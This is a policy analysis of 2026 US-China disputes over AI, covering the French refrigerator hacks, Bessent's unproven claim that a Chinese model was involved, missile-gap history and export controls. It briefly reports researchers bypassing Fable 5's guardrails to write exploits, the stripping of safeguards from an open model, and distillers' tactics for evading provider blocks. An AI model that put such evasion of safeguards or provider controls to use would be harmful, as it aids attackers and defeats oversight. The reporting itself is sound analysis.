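On the night of 11 October 2026, hackers got into the refrigeration controllers of hundreds of French supermarkets and forced the equipment to defrost. Some units reached 50°C and a few caught fire. At first nobody said who had done it or how, according to *Piratage des réfrigérateurs de supermarchés français* (2026).

The hackers had plenty of targets. A few days before the attack, the security company IPinfo had scanned the internet and found 1,331 control panels for one Danish maker's systems open to the public in France, more than in the rest of the world put together. About 85 per cent of them ran software with known flaws. Tom's Guide's *Après la cyberattaque des supermarchés, les experts craignent le pire* reports that Vincent Strubel, who heads France's cybersecurity agency, told the Senate on 21 October that the hackers had exploited weak passwords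 and equipment connected directly to the internet, not the flaws that researchers had published. Laurence's *Cyberattaque des frigos* reports that his agency has advised against such connections since 2014 but cannot make supermarkets comply.

At that point the public knew of a simple break-in, with no known culprit and no sign of AI. On 28 October China's Ministry of State Security cited the break-in as a warning to Chinese readers. According to *US uses French supermarket cyberattacks to smear Chinese AI* (Yin, 2026), the ministry wrote that cyberattacks can now damage physical systems, and recommended strong passwords and less remote access. In Yin's summary, the ministry accused no country.

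On 9 November, France blamed the sabotage on Shahid Kaveh, a cyber unit of Iran's Revolutionary Guards. The Straits Times' *France accuses Iran of being behind supermarket refrigerator hacks* reports that French officials said they had linked the unit to the computers used, matched the method to its earlier attacks and found traces of Farsi. Acento's *Francia convoca al embajador iraní por los ciberataques contra sistemas de refrigeración* (2026) adds that a propaganda outlet associated with the unit had publicised the operation on 13 October. Iran's foreign ministry rejected the charge. Outsiders cannot check all of the French evidence, but it is specific, and none of the evidence described in these reports involves AI. The US secretary of state, Marco Rubio, was in Paris that day and took questions about the attack. His remarks in Montana Public Radio's *France accuses Iran of cyber 'sabotage'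 in fridge attacks* (2026) are only about Iran.

Three days later, Bessent also linked the attacks to China. "That was a Chinese model," he said at the Heritage Foundation, adding that Iranians had used it, according to The Straits Times' *Bessent ties attacks on French fridges to Chinese AI model*. He did not say which model, as Báo Mới's *Mỹ cáo buộc mô hình AI Trung Quốc đứng sau các vụ* (2026) notes, and he gave no public evidence. International Business Times' *Bessent Warns Of Dangers Of Chinese AI* (2026) reported that nobody had independently confirmed the claim.

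Bessent also spoke of 150 grocery stores, far fewer than anyone else had counted. Reuters at first reported about 350 supermarkets, according to Business Today's *Can hackers take control of your smart fridge?*. Later counts passed 400, and the French report of 9 November gave 700 commercial sites. That figure is higher partly because it includes butchers, a slaughterhouse and food factories. Bessent could still be right about the model, but his number suggests that he was not reading from a technical report.

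Bessent may still be right. The US government could have intelligence that it does not want to publish, and Iranian hackers could well have used a cheap Chinese model to find exposed controllers or write commands for them. Proving this would require records from the attackers' machines, like those that showed DeepSeek's models were behind many Artex attacks. Even such records would not establish how much the model had helped. An adviser at the security firm Huntress told Tom's Guide that attackers can find exposed equipment with ordinary search engines for connected devices. Where that equipment also had weak passwords, a model might have saved the hackers some time without giving them an ability they lacked. Because Bessent blamed missing guardrails, he would also have to show that a better-guarded model would have refused to help.

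### What the retelling added

The day after Bessent's speech, Yin quoted Hu Qimu, a professor at Huaqiao University, who pointed out that there was no public technical evidence. That objection was fair, but Hu also made an accusation, that Washington could use the incident as another pretext for suppressing China's AI development. He cited American restrictions on Chinese companies as background but gave no evidence of why Bessent had made this particular remark.

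Both versions became stronger as others repeated them. *Cybersecurity, l'ultima arma USA*, published on the Italian website L'Antidiplomatico, repeated the rebuttal and called the accusation unfounded, which goes further than saying that Bessent had published no evidence. The site also presented the security ministry's October article as a technical analysis that blamed connected devices rather than AI. The ministry wrote that article two weeks before Bessent spoke, so it could not have been a reply to him.

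An AI-generated summary above the Straits Times article said that Bessent had linked a Chinese model to an attack on France's public blood bank as well, but in the article's quotations he mentioned only grocery stores. Readers of the summary would therefore have read of Chinese involvement in an attack that France had not yet blamed on anyone. When an interviewer asked the foreign minister, Jean-Noël Barrot, whether Iran was responsible for the blood bank attack too, he said he could not answer while investigations continued, according to Boursorama's *Cyberattaque contre des frigos* (2026).

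On 20 November, the Republican chairmen of two House committees published a report on Chinese AI models. They made 12 recommendations, including a ban on Chinese models in federal systems and in sensitive parts of critical infrastructure, according to Yeni Şafak's *Lawmakers urge ban on Chinese AI models in US systems*.

The policy demand did not result from the events before it, although the incident, attribution, accusation, rebuttal and demand followed one another within six weeks. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and its partner had launched their investigation in April, half a year before the attack on French refrigerators. Their foreword cites breaches of South Korean banks in late September and early October, not the French attack, as its early warning. Mint's *Chinese AI models powered SpaceX-owned Cursor* shows that a ban on DeepSeek in federal civilian agencies was also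 public before Bessent spoke.

The committees also had better evidence than Bessent, so members of Congress who read it did not have to rely on his remark about refrigerators. The committees cite an American developer's finding that the newest open-weight model from Zhipu, a Chinese company also known as Z.ai, could build complete cyber exploits about as well as Mythos Preview. Its maker had considered Mythos Preview, an American model, too dangerous for general release five months earlier. The committees add that an attacker can strip the safeguards from Zhipu's model for a few thousand dollars' worth of computing.

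The remark also did not stop the two governments from talking. Two days before he made it, Bessent had said that they would set up their alert channel for AI incidents and should have "no illusions" about their differences, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Eight days after the remark, he announced that Trump and Xi had agreed that AI should not make major military decisions by itself, according to Report's *Trump and Xi agree to restrict AI use in military operations* (2026). In the same interview, he repeated his accusation in a broader form. Beijing evidently did not consider the charge serious enough to cancel a summit over it. France, which had suffered the attack, threatened to retaliate against Tehran.

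### An accusation used to justify spying

Earlier in the year, officials had used the same complaint to justify plans for automated reconnaissance of Chinese infrastructure. The press reported that the Pentagon was talking to leading AI companies about tools that would search China's power grids, utilities and sensitive networks for flaws American forces could exploit in a conflict. The Chinese Foreign Ministry's *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson's Remarks on the U.S. Using AI to Empower Cyberattacks* (2026) quotes a person familiar with the Pentagon's position, who called this "a response to what's coming out of China and the lack of guardrails".

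A Chinese television reporter asked Mao Ning, a spokeswoman for the ministry, about this, and the ministry published her answer on 3 March. She called the United States "the leading source of instability in cyberspace" and accused it of asking technology companies to serve its political and military aims. She said China had complained through several channels and would protect its networks "with all measures necessary", but she did not discuss Chinese guardrails.

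This is close to the spiral that critics of the accusation fear. The American side cites Chinese recklessness as a reason to search Chinese power grids for weaknesses. To Beijing, the search looks like preparation for cutting off China's power in a war, whatever the Pentagon's motive. That gives China a new example to support its own charge that the United States recognises no limits on military AI. Jiang Bin made that charge eight days later when he warned of "technological runaway", though he was answering a question about a different Pentagon demand.

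But Mao's answer also gives a reason to doubt that the accusation caused anything. She said that the United States had been attacking China's critical infrastructure, and placing tools inside it for later use, since before AI existed. If that is true, American forces already wanted to find the weak points of the Chinese grid, and AI helped them look faster. The "lack of guardrails" would then be a new explanation for something they were already doing. It is also a strange explanation, because finding flaws in a power station doesn't put guardrails on a Chinese model. At most, the ability to retaliate might deter Beijing from using such a model itself.

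The only source for the American justification is one unnamed person. China issued a statement and promised countermeasures without specifying them. Mao's ministry kept to the same approach on 8 October, when Reuters asked her about the use of Chinese AI in cyberattacks. She replied that China opposed hacking and also opposed spreading disinformation for political purposes, according to Báo Mới.

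### The missile gap

Historians can now compare Cold War alarm about Soviet missiles with the facts. In August 1957 the Soviet Union tested an intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM), a rocket that can carry a nuclear warhead from one continent to another. In October a rocket of the same type put Sputnik, the first artificial satellite, into orbit. A month later the Gaither committee, a panel of experts that President Eisenhower had appointed, warned him in a secret report that Soviet missiles might be able to destroy most American bombers on the ground by 1959. The *Washington Post* soon reported the gist. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, added to the alarm by boasting that his factories were turning out missiles like sausages.

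Democrats accused Eisenhower of letting the country fall behind. Senator John F. Kennedy took up the "missile gap" in 1958 and used it in his campaign for president in 1960. Forecasts of the Soviet force in 1961 fell as that year approached:

| Date of forecast or estimate | Who made it | Soviet ICBMs in 1961 |
|---|---|---|
| 1958 | Joseph Alsop, a newspaper columnist | 1,000 |
| August 1958 | US intelligence agencies | Perhaps 500, or by 1962 at the latest |
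| February 1960 | US intelligence agencies | 140 to 200 by the middle of the year |
| June 1961 | US intelligence agencies | 50 to 100 launchers |
| September 1961 | US intelligence agencies | 10 to 25 launchers |
| Later histories | Historians | About four launchers ready for use |

The early estimates were so high because analysts calculated how many missiles Soviet factories could build and assumed that Moscow would build that many. But the first Soviet ICBM was huge and clumsy, and Khrushchev deployed only a few while his engineers worked on a better one.

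Eisenhower had reason to doubt the missile gap. American U-2 spy planes had photographed parts of the Soviet Union since 1956 and had found no large missile force. But this evidence was incomplete, and he did not want to reveal the flights by publishing it. The Soviets shot down a U-2 on 1 May 1960, which ended the flights over their territory. In August, the first successful Corona spy satellite sent back a capsule of film that covered more Soviet territory than all the U-2 flights together. Over the next year, more satellites photographed most of the places where missiles could have been.

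Kennedy's defence secretary, Robert McNamara, studied the evidence when he took office and told reporters in February 1961 that there was no missile gap, or at least none in the Soviets' favour. The White House quickly disowned the remark. In March Kennedy asked Congress for ten more submarines armed with Polaris nuclear missiles, which raised the planned total from 19 to 29. He also asked for more capacity to produce the Minuteman, a new ICBM. In October, after the estimate of Soviet launchers had dropped to between 10 and 25, McNamara's deputy, Roswell Gilpatric, announced that the United States could do at least as much damage after a Soviet first strike as the Soviets could do by striking first.

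The build-up continued. By 1967 the United States had 1,054 ICBMs and 41 Polaris submarines.

One reason was politics at home. The air force wanted far more missiles than it got. David Halberstam writes in *The Best and the Brightest* (1972) that White House aides argued 450 missiles would serve as well as the 950 McNamara proposed. McNamara agreed, but told Kennedy that 950 was the smallest number he could take to Congress. Another reason was uncertainty about Soviet plans. McNamara said in a 1967 speech that the United States had insured itself against what the Soviets might build later, and that it would not have needed so many missiles if it had had better information. By about 1970 the Soviet Union had more ICBMs than the United States, although it had its own reasons to build them, including its humiliation in the Cuban missile crisis of 1962.

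The American missile programmes began before the accusation. Eisenhower had given ICBMs top priority in 1955, and the navy began work on Polaris in 1956. The alarm probably made the programmes faster and larger. It also made them hard to cut, even after satellites corrected the estimate of Soviet missiles, because a president who had campaigned on Soviet superiority would have looked foolish or weak if he had then ordered fewer missiles.

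The comparison with AI fits claims that a rival is pulling ahead better than claims that a rival is careless, which nobody made about Soviet missiles. An analyst can count launchers in a photograph but can't see in one whether a laboratory's agents stay inside their test environment. The closest thing to satellite evidence is a test of a published model. As Qian has pointed out, such tests have consistently put Chinese models behind American ones without making Washington feel secure. The missile precedent is also a reason not to assume that Bessent has secret proof about the refrigerators, since in the late 1950s the secret evidence was weaker than the public alarm.

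### Experiments and texts

If accusations speed up the race through public opinion, an experiment should be able to detect it. Baobao Zhang and Allan Dafoe came close to running one in June 2018, as part of a survey of 2,000 American adults that they published in *Artificial Intelligence: American Attitudes and Trends* (2019). Everyone in the experiment first read that leading analysts believed an AI arms race between the United States and China was beginning. The researchers then assigned people at random to read nothing more or one of three short news items:

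- The first argued that the United States should invest heavily to stay ahead of China.
- The second warned that an arms race could raise the risk of a catastrophic war.
- The third gave the same warning but appealed to the good of all humanity.

Finally, people rated two policies. One was to invest more in military AI to avoid falling behind China, even if this made the arms race worse. The other was to work hard to cooperate with China, even if this meant giving up some American advantages.

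On average, people weakly agreed with both policies. Their answers to the two questions were almost unrelated (correlation −0.05), so most did not treat the policies as alternatives. The argument for staying ahead of China barely changed people's views. Only the item about the risk of war had a clear effect, reducing agreement with more military investment by 27 per cent.

This result is weak evidence against the theory that talk of a race stirs up the public. But even the comparison group read in the introduction that a race was beginning, so the first news item may have had little effect because the introduction had already influenced everyone. The experiment is also more than eight years old, and few Americans had used a chatbot then.

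The experiment did not include an accusation that China's AI was out of control, so the effect of such an accusation remains unclear. The claim "Their AI is dangerous" combines a warning that AI can cause a disaster with an accusation that the rival is to blame. The warning resembles the one that made people less keen on an arms race, while the accusation resembles the argument that left them unmoved. A useful new experiment would give one group a report of an AI accident that names no country, a second group the same report with China named, and a third group the report with an American company named. It would then ask all of them about spending, safety rules and talks. The difference between the first two groups' answers would measure the effect of naming China.

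Counting words in texts can show how common race talk is, but not its effects. In *Mainframes* (2020), Andrew Imbrie and colleagues at Georgetown University analysed more than 4,000 English-language articles about AI published over seven years. The number that described AI as a competition rose, but their share of all articles about AI fell because writing on other aspects of AI grew faster. The amount of race talk can therefore grow simply because more is being written about AI.

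Elsa Kania's *Battlefield Singularity* (2017), a study of Chinese military writings on AI, found that strategists had paid close attention to American defence programmes. They had also drawn lessons from the 2016 victory of AlphaGo, a program built by Google's DeepMind, over a champion of the board game Go. Both showed what Americans could do or planned to do. The study predates the present accusations, so it cannot rule out that accusations also influence Chinese planners. But it suggests that these planners look first at American capabilities and budgets, and they would learn little about either from a complaint about China's guardrails.

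### Would they race anyway?

Companies earn money from better models, and armies want whatever a rival's army might get. These motives may be strong enough that developers would hurry even if officials stopped accusing other countries.

The events of July 2026 fit this explanation. According to Transformer's *DeepSeek's boss made the case for export controls*, the release of Kimi K3 threw Washington into a panic, and the administration debated how to respond. A strong product set this off. Officials complained at the time about the copying of American models and its economic effects. The newsletter argued that national security was the better reason to act, since Chinese companies had worse safety practices and tended to publish their models. So officials already wanted to retaliate while others were still suggesting safety as a reason.

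A shortage of chips may prevent Chinese developers from speeding up much in response to an accusation. In comments to investors that leaked in July, DeepSeek's chief executive, Liang Wenfeng, said he needed 200,000 of Huawei's chips to train a frontier model and could get only 16,000. He expected the shortage to last at least three years. A laboratory in that position is already using all the computing power it can find. An accusation could still persuade the Chinese government to put more money into chip factories, but laboratories would not benefit for years, and American export controls give Beijing a much stronger reason to spend the money.

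Beijing also has commercial reasons to support open models. The House Homeland Security Committee says that China has a state policy of building an open-source AI system with international influence, and that its leading developers survive heavy losses with help from state investors and subsidised computing. The committee believes the aim is to gain market share and make foreign customers dependent over the long term. If that is correct, American complaints about guardrails could make the models harder to sell, but China would have reason to pursue this strategy even without them.

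Companies with a financial interest can also push back against an accusation. When ideas for restricting Chinese open models circulated in July, Nvidia, Microsoft, Dell and other large companies signed a letter defending open-weight models. The start-up investor Y Combinator and 178 other founders and companies signed another, citing a survey in which nearly half of the founders who replied used such models in their products. The Atlantic Council's *Why banning open-source AI is a bad idea* compares the alarm with earlier ones over strong encryption in the 1990s and Bitcoin around 2021. Each time, officials found a misuse, treated the technology itself as the threat and sought a ban, but neither alarm led to an outright ban.

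One way to judge whether an accusation drives a policy is to ask whether the policy would reduce the danger that the accuser describes. The House committees want a "national American open-weight initiative" with public computing power, according to Mint. If Congress pays for it, the United States will develop more AI, faster, after months of warnings about Chinese models. But the initiative would only add to the supply of models that nobody can withdraw once they are released. It would do much more to counter American customers' preference for cheap Chinese products. A ban on Chinese models in federal offices would protect those offices from hidden flaws, but it would not stop a hacker in Tehran from using the models.

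This test is not conclusive, because people sometimes choose a bad remedy for a danger they sincerely fear. An accusation can also build support for a policy without being the main reason for it. Members of Congress who would not vote for a subsidy to American software companies may vote for protection against Chinese hacking machines. The Straits Times reported that Trump used talk of a race in a similar way in late August, when he warned that the backlash against data centres could give China an advantage. If such arguments persuade a few town councils, developers will get computing power sooner, even though they already wanted it for commercial reasons.

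The effects of an accusation may also take years to appear. A House committee warned in 2012 that equipment from the Chinese companies Huawei and ZTE endangered American networks. Small carriers kept buying it because it was cheap and worked, and Congress paid for a $5 billion programme to remove it only years later. Bessent's remark about the refrigerators had no visible effect on development in the three weeks to early December 2026, but that is weak evidence about the next five years.

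Companies may react before governments do. Cursor, an American coding tool that SpaceX bought in August, had built one of its models on Moonshot's Kimi K2.5. It told the House committees that it would explore phasing out Chinese models because of "geopolitical risk", Mint reports. Cursor did not cite a failed safety test or an attack. But SpaceX also develops Grok, a competing family of models, so it had a good commercial reason to drop Kimi even before politicians complained.

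## What accusations have done to export policy

Since 2022 the United States has restricted what Chinese companies can buy, rent or copy from its AI industry, and China has begun to restrict what leaves its own. Only one of the main American measures rested chiefly on a fear that a model's guardrails would fail, and it targeted an American company. The United States has usually justified its measures against China by citing military use, theft or its own lead in AI. China did cite human control over AI when it proposed export controls in October 2026, but its draft is most lenient towards open models, which developers cannot withdraw once they are released.

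Officials can leave their real reasons out of a rule, so the evidence of its purpose also includes whom it affects and what a government accepts in return for dropping it.

| Date | Measure | Stated reason | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2022 and October 2023 | US limits on selling China advanced chips and chipmaking machines | China's military modernisation | Still the basis of US policy |
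| January 2025 | US "AI Diffusion Rule" on chips and model files worldwide | Keeping advanced AI from malicious actors | Never enforced in full, and rescinded in November 2026 |
| November 2025 | US suspends a rule on affiliates of blacklisted firms, and China suspends rare-earth controls | A bargain between Trump and Xi | One-year truce |
| January 2026 | US considers sales of Nvidia's H200 chip to China case by case | American leadership in AI | Few Chinese orders |
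| June 2026 | US bars foreigners from Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5 | A way round Fable's guardrails | Lifted within about three weeks |
| July to September 2026 | US threatens sanctions over distillation, then issues an advisory | Theft | No blacklisting by mid-October |
| October 2026 | China proposes controls on 23 AI technologies | Misuse, national security and human control | Exporters have to register at once |
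| November 2026 | US limits the renting of chips in overseas data centres | Evasion of the chip rules | In force since 19 November |

### Chips before 2026

The first broad controls, in October 2022, limited China's access to advanced AI chips and the machines that make them. Mondaq's *Higher Fences And An Increasingly Bigger Yard* says they were meant to counter China's military modernisation. A year later, the Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce Department office that writes export controls, tightened them by adding somewhat weaker chips and extending licensing to 43 countries, to stop Chinese buyers from getting chips through intermediaries. The bureau again gave a military reason, calling the chips "critical for military advantage".

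President Biden's last major export rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (January 2025), came closer to a concern about control. It would have required licences for advanced chips almost everywhere, and it added controls on exporting the files of certain advanced closed models. The trade lawyers Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg summarise the aim as keeping advanced AI from malicious actors while giving access to buyers who accepted safety and security conditions. The concern was who might obtain a powerful American model, and it did not depend on Chinese laboratories being careless.

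The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the AI Diffusion Rule, after protests from industry and allied countries, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). Instead, it issued guidance that chip suppliers should watch for customers who train models for Chinese companies, because such models might support weapons of mass destruction or military intelligence, according to Mondaq's *BIS Rescinds Its AI Diffusion Rule And Issues Compliance Guidance*.

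### Selling the H200

On 8 December 2025 Trump announced that Nvidia could sell China its H200 chip, and AMD a comparable one, in exchange for a 25 per cent fee to the US government, according to the law firm Pillsbury. A rule issued in January 2026 put this into effect. Officials now consider each application to export these chips on its merits, whereas before they refused them by default.

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) sets the conditions. The seller must show that no American customer will wait longer because of the sale. It may ship at most half as many of the chips to China and Macau as it has shipped to customers in the United States. An independent American laboratory must check that the chips are no more powerful than the seller claims, and the buyer must keep unauthorised parties from using them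 remotely. These conditions protect American supply and limit who can use the chips, but they do not require the buyer to test its AI models for safety.

The Bureau of Industry and Security justified the change by "the national security benefits of U.S. leadership in artificial intelligence (AI)". In a Bureau statement, its head, Jeffrey Kessler, said the sales would "strengthen the American technology ecosystem". Ten months later John Moolenaar, the Republican who chairs the House Select Committee on the CCP, welcomed new limits on chips because they would "help protect America's lead in the AI race", according to the committee's *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting* (2026). American leadership has thus served as a reason both to sell China chips and to withhold them. The sales would have been much harder to defend if the administration had believed Chinese laboratories were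 about to cause a catastrophe.

### Restrictions as bargaining chips

In September 2025 the Bureau of Industry and Security extended its restrictions on blacklisted companies to their affiliates. Ten days after the rule took effect, Beijing announced broad controls on exports of rare earths, metals that manufacturers need for magnets and electronics. Trump and Xi then met in South Korea, and both sides suspended their new controls for a year. China also agreed to license exports of gallium, germanium, antimony and graphite to American users (Squire Patton Boggs, 2025). The Bureau's suspension lasts until 9 November 2026 (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2025).

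This is the clearest case of one country's restriction provoking another's, and it did not involve an accusation of uncontrolled AI. The episode also made the US government more cautious. By June 2026 a panel of US agencies had approved adding the AI developer DeepSeek, the memory-chip maker CXMT and more than 100 other Chinese firms to the Entity List, a blacklist of companies that need a licence to receive American technology. Stan (2026), in *US holds off blacklisting DeepSeek and 100-plus Chinese firms*, reports that the administration held off on the listings to avoid friction with Beijing.

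### The order against Anthropic

In the same month, the administration responded within days to a failure of guardrails. Researchers at Amazon had bypassed the protections on Fable 5, the public version of Anthropic's strongest model, and used the model to look for software flaws and write programs that exploit them. The Commerce Department then ordered Anthropic to suspend access for all foreign nationals. Engadget's *US government allows Anthropic to redeploy its Mythos and Fable AI models* (2026) notes that the order covered foreign nationals in the United States and on Anthropic's own staff. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality, so it cut off everyone, according to ITPro's *Why the US imposed export controls on Anthropic's Fable and Mythos models*.

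*White House lifts export control on Anthropic* (Gold, 2026) reports Anthropic's objection that the technique was simple and that other public models had similar weaknesses. If so, the order removed only one of several tools that attackers could have used. But it also won the government concessions. Anthropic blocked most uses of the technique with classifiers, smaller AI systems that monitor conversations and stop dangerous requests. It admitted that they might also block harmless requests more often. It also promised the government information about misuse and earlier access to future models that could affect national security.

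The department first let about 100 American organisations use Mythos 5 again, and on 30 June it lifted the remaining controls. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said the work with Anthropic would "strengthen America's leadership in AI".

This order fits the charge of missing guardrails better than any other American measure. But it can't have had much effect on China, because Anthropic did not offer its models there. Those who lost access were mostly paying customers in the United States and allied countries. A complaint about guardrails is also easier to act on against a domestic company. Commerce was able to negotiate with Anthropic and get new safeguards in about three weeks, but it has no such leverage over Moonshot AI or DeepSeek.

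### Distillation

Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent threatened Chinese developers with sanctions on 21 July, days after Moonshot released Kimi K3. He told Fox Business that the administration could sanction foreign companies for "stealing from our great companies", according to SiliconANGLE's *US Treasury Secretary Bessent threatens sanctions against Chinese AI model makers* (2026). Axios had reported the day before that the administration was considering a complete ban on Chinese open models, but officials distanced themselves from that report.

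Distillation works best when the copied answers include the model's written reasoning. American companies use the technique too, but their terms forbid customers to use it to build a rival. In September the joint advisory, NSA, CISA and FBI's *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026), described how Chinese developers get round this:

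- They buy access through "transfer stations", a grey market of middlemen who hide where a request comes from.
- They buy premium subscriptions in bulk and share them among teams.
- They spread requests over many providers, and software switches to another route when a company blocks one.

The agencies named six companies and wrote that the Chinese government "likely" knew. They advised American companies to look for suspicious accounts, share what they find, and subtly alter the answers they give suspected copiers to make the data less useful.

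Some of the dates in the advisory are hard to reconcile. Its list of models that DeepSeek copied between late 2024 and mid-2025 includes GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which came out in August and September 2025. It links the copying to DeepSeek's R1, which is older than most of the models on the list. The agencies also wrote that Moonshot used significant data from Fable 5 to train Kimi K3, although Fable was available for only a few days in June and about two weeks in July before Kimi K3 appeared. Moonshot could have added such data late in training. These problems are a reason to be careful with the details, but they do not refute the charge, which Anthropic and OpenAI had also made from their own records.

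The advisory's summary says the copying threatens "U.S. technological leadership". The advisory later warns that better Chinese models could strengthen military and cyberattack capabilities, according to ANI's *US NSA and other agencies warn China AI firms copying capabilities*. The agencies were worried about Chinese models becoming more capable, whereas Bessent's complaint two months later was about guardrails.

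China's foreign ministry called the claims "unfounded accusations or smears", according to ABC News' *China hits back at US claims of 'malicious' AI distillation* (2026). Its commerce ministry replied that many AI companies use distillation and accused the United States of seeking a "monopoly of the AI industry", according to an NPR report carried by KDLL. On the day of the advisory, Bessent said that the Chinese "can never get ahead of us" by distilling. A company that only copies tends to stay behind, but it can stay close behind at much lower cost, which threatens American developers' income.

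*Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026) reports that the threat of sanctions had not led to any blacklisting by mid-October. Meanwhile, Anthropic had stopped users from editing the record of a conversation, which some had done to extract the model's reasoning, and had separated its older models from its newer ones.

### Renting chips abroad

American rules kept the best chips out of China, but Chinese companies could still rent time on them in other countries. In ChinaTalk's *EMERGENCY EDITION*, recorded in January 2025, the chip analyst Dylan Patel said that Malaysia had added about three gigawatts of data-centre capacity in a few years. That was roughly as much as Meta had worldwide at the start of 2024, and much of the Malaysian capacity served ByteDance and other Chinese companies.

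On 15 November 2026 the Bureau released a rule to limit this. A supplier now needs a licence to sell advanced chips to any foreign data centre that it knows provides Chinese companies with more than 12 million units of computing power. The Bureau calculates a chip's units as twice its peak rate of multiply-and-add operations, times the number of bits in each. An H200 counts for 15,832 units, so 758 of them reach the limit, as do 334 of Nvidia's newer B200s, according to National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026). The permitted amount is very small compared with the 200,000 Huawei chips that Liang Wenfeng of DeepSeek wanted for training a frontier model.

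Suppliers must also find out who their customers' customers are. If a data centre refuses to tell a supplier, the Bureau presumes the supplier knows that the sale would break the export rules. Exports to Singapore, Malaysia, Indonesia, Thailand and Brazil now usually need a licence, and foreign factories have fewer ways to make advanced chips for Chinese designers.

The timing makes this rule the best candidate for a measure produced by Bessent's accusation. He gave his speech about Chinese models without guardrails on 12 November, and the rule came out three days later. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) states that the rule was "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury, which Bessent heads, and the National Security Council. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced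 AI Chips* (2026) reads this unusual wording as a sign that the agencies disagreed about issuing the rule.

But a 132-page rule takes more than three days to write. The House of Representatives had already passed a bill on remote access in January. In May the Bureau reminded exporters that they needed licences to supply Chinese-owned firms outside China, according to the law firm Greenberg Traurig. The stated purpose of the November rule is to stop foreign actors from using American computing power "to threaten U.S. national security and foreign policy interests", as quoted in Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026). The press release is about companies evading the existing limits and does not mention guardrails.

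A scandal better explains why the rule came out that week. Associated Press' *Trump Administration Moves to Block China from Indirect Access* (2026) reports that Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, had just resigned after scrutiny of his ties to a former head of Megaspeed, a Singapore company that US authorities suspect of diverting Nvidia chips to China. Huang has since returned to the job. Rush Doshi, who worked on China policy in the Biden White House, said that this controversy drove the rule, according to VOA's *US moves to restrict China's remote access to advanced SI chips*. Doshi was not in the government at the time, so this is an informed guess. At most, Bessent's accusation helped make the case for something that Congress and his own department already wanted.

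The same rule formally abolished the Biden-era control on model files. That control applied to closed models, whose makers have strong commercial reasons to keep the files secret, so the practical loss may be small. But it was the only American export rule in force on where dangerous models could go, and the administration dropped it in the same week that Bessent warned of a "big incident" caused by AI.

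### Chinese open-weight models

Bessent's complaint about Chinese open models has not so far led to a general ban on them. Zhou describes three narrower responses: technical defences against distillation, bans on government purchases, and support for American open models. The ban on DeepSeek in federal civilian agencies predates Bessent's speech, and on 20 November the House committees were still asking for more.

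Export controls are also poorly suited to this problem. They govern what leaves the United States, while Kimi and DeepSeek's models come in as free downloads. *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026) argues that once a model is published, such controls can work only at certain chokepoints. The US government could still blacklist a Chinese developer or deny it the chips to train its next model, but neither step would affect the models that attackers have already downloaded.

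### China's draft list

On 16 October China's commerce and science ministries proposed adding 40 technologies, 23 of which concern AI, to the country's list of technologies whose export is banned or requires a licence. A commerce ministry spokesperson said the rules would help "ensure that AI remains under human control", as quoted in The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* (2026). The ministry also warned that criminals or other non-state groups could use AI to attack critical infrastructure. Four weeks later Bessent accused China of ignoring much the same danger.

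China's draft export controls would restrict the core technology of models trained by companies on "important data" with at least two trillion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training). The restrictions would also cover models that rank among the world's top ten on measures such as performance and use. According to Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026), the draft would ban exports of 14 of the 40 technologies outright, including the core technology of large models trained on sensitive state data and of AI agents that serve national defence or core government work.

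The draft treats open models leniently, although they would need the tightest rules if human control were its main purpose. It exempts open-source technology that is already public and promises streamlined or automatic licences for other open-source exports. Kimi K3 is large enough to meet the size threshold, but is unlikely to face much of an obstacle because it is open. The draft also includes 12 solar and five biomedical technologies, which have nothing to do with AI escaping human control.

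ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) explains most of the list more convincingly. In recent years Beijing has used the list mainly for technologies that other countries depend on, such as rare-earth processing, so that it can apply pressure when it needs to. It added algorithms in 2020, after the first Trump administration threatened to ban TikTok unless its Chinese owner sold the American business. China seems to have added the safety argument to a policy it wanted for leverage and to keep secrets at home. The argument may be sincere for military agents and tools that write malicious software, because a government has obvious reasons to worry about who gets them.

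The proposal's one immediate effect is that, since 16 October, companies have had to register exports of all 40 technologies in advance, including deals already under way. ChinaTalk found no precedent for this in earlier revisions of the list and thinks Beijing wants better data before it decides what to license.

China has also been slow to buy the chips that Washington now allows. Bessent said in November that there was "a paucity of orders" for the H200 because the Chinese were trying to develop their own chips, according to TechRadar's *US government says Trump and Xi both believe humans should always be*. Such low orders are odd for an industry so short of computing power. They may be partly because, until November, a Chinese company could rent B200s in Malaysia, each with more than twice the processing power of an H200. If so, orders should rise as the new rule takes hold. Continued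 low orders would support Bessent's explanation.

### What the controls have achieved

The controls have made chips scarce in China. Liang was short of Huawei's chips, but he probably would not have depended on Huawei if he could have freely bought Nvidia's best chips. *U.S. moves to prevent China from remotely accessing advanced semi-conductor chips* (Pak, 2026) reports that Haishi Li, an economist at Hong Kong University, expects the November rule to raise Chinese companies' costs and slow their innovation.

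The effect on the models is harder to see. After four years of controls, the best Chinese models are an estimated six to nine months behind the American ones. Supporters can argue that the gap would otherwise have closed, and critics that it is small for so much effort. Nobody knows how large it would be without the controls, and Chinese companies have had other ways to keep up, including distillation. According to the US agencies, distillation saves computing power, electricity and basic research, so a shortage of chips gives a laboratory more reason to copy. The chip rules may therefore have encouraged some of the behaviour that Bessent wants to punish.

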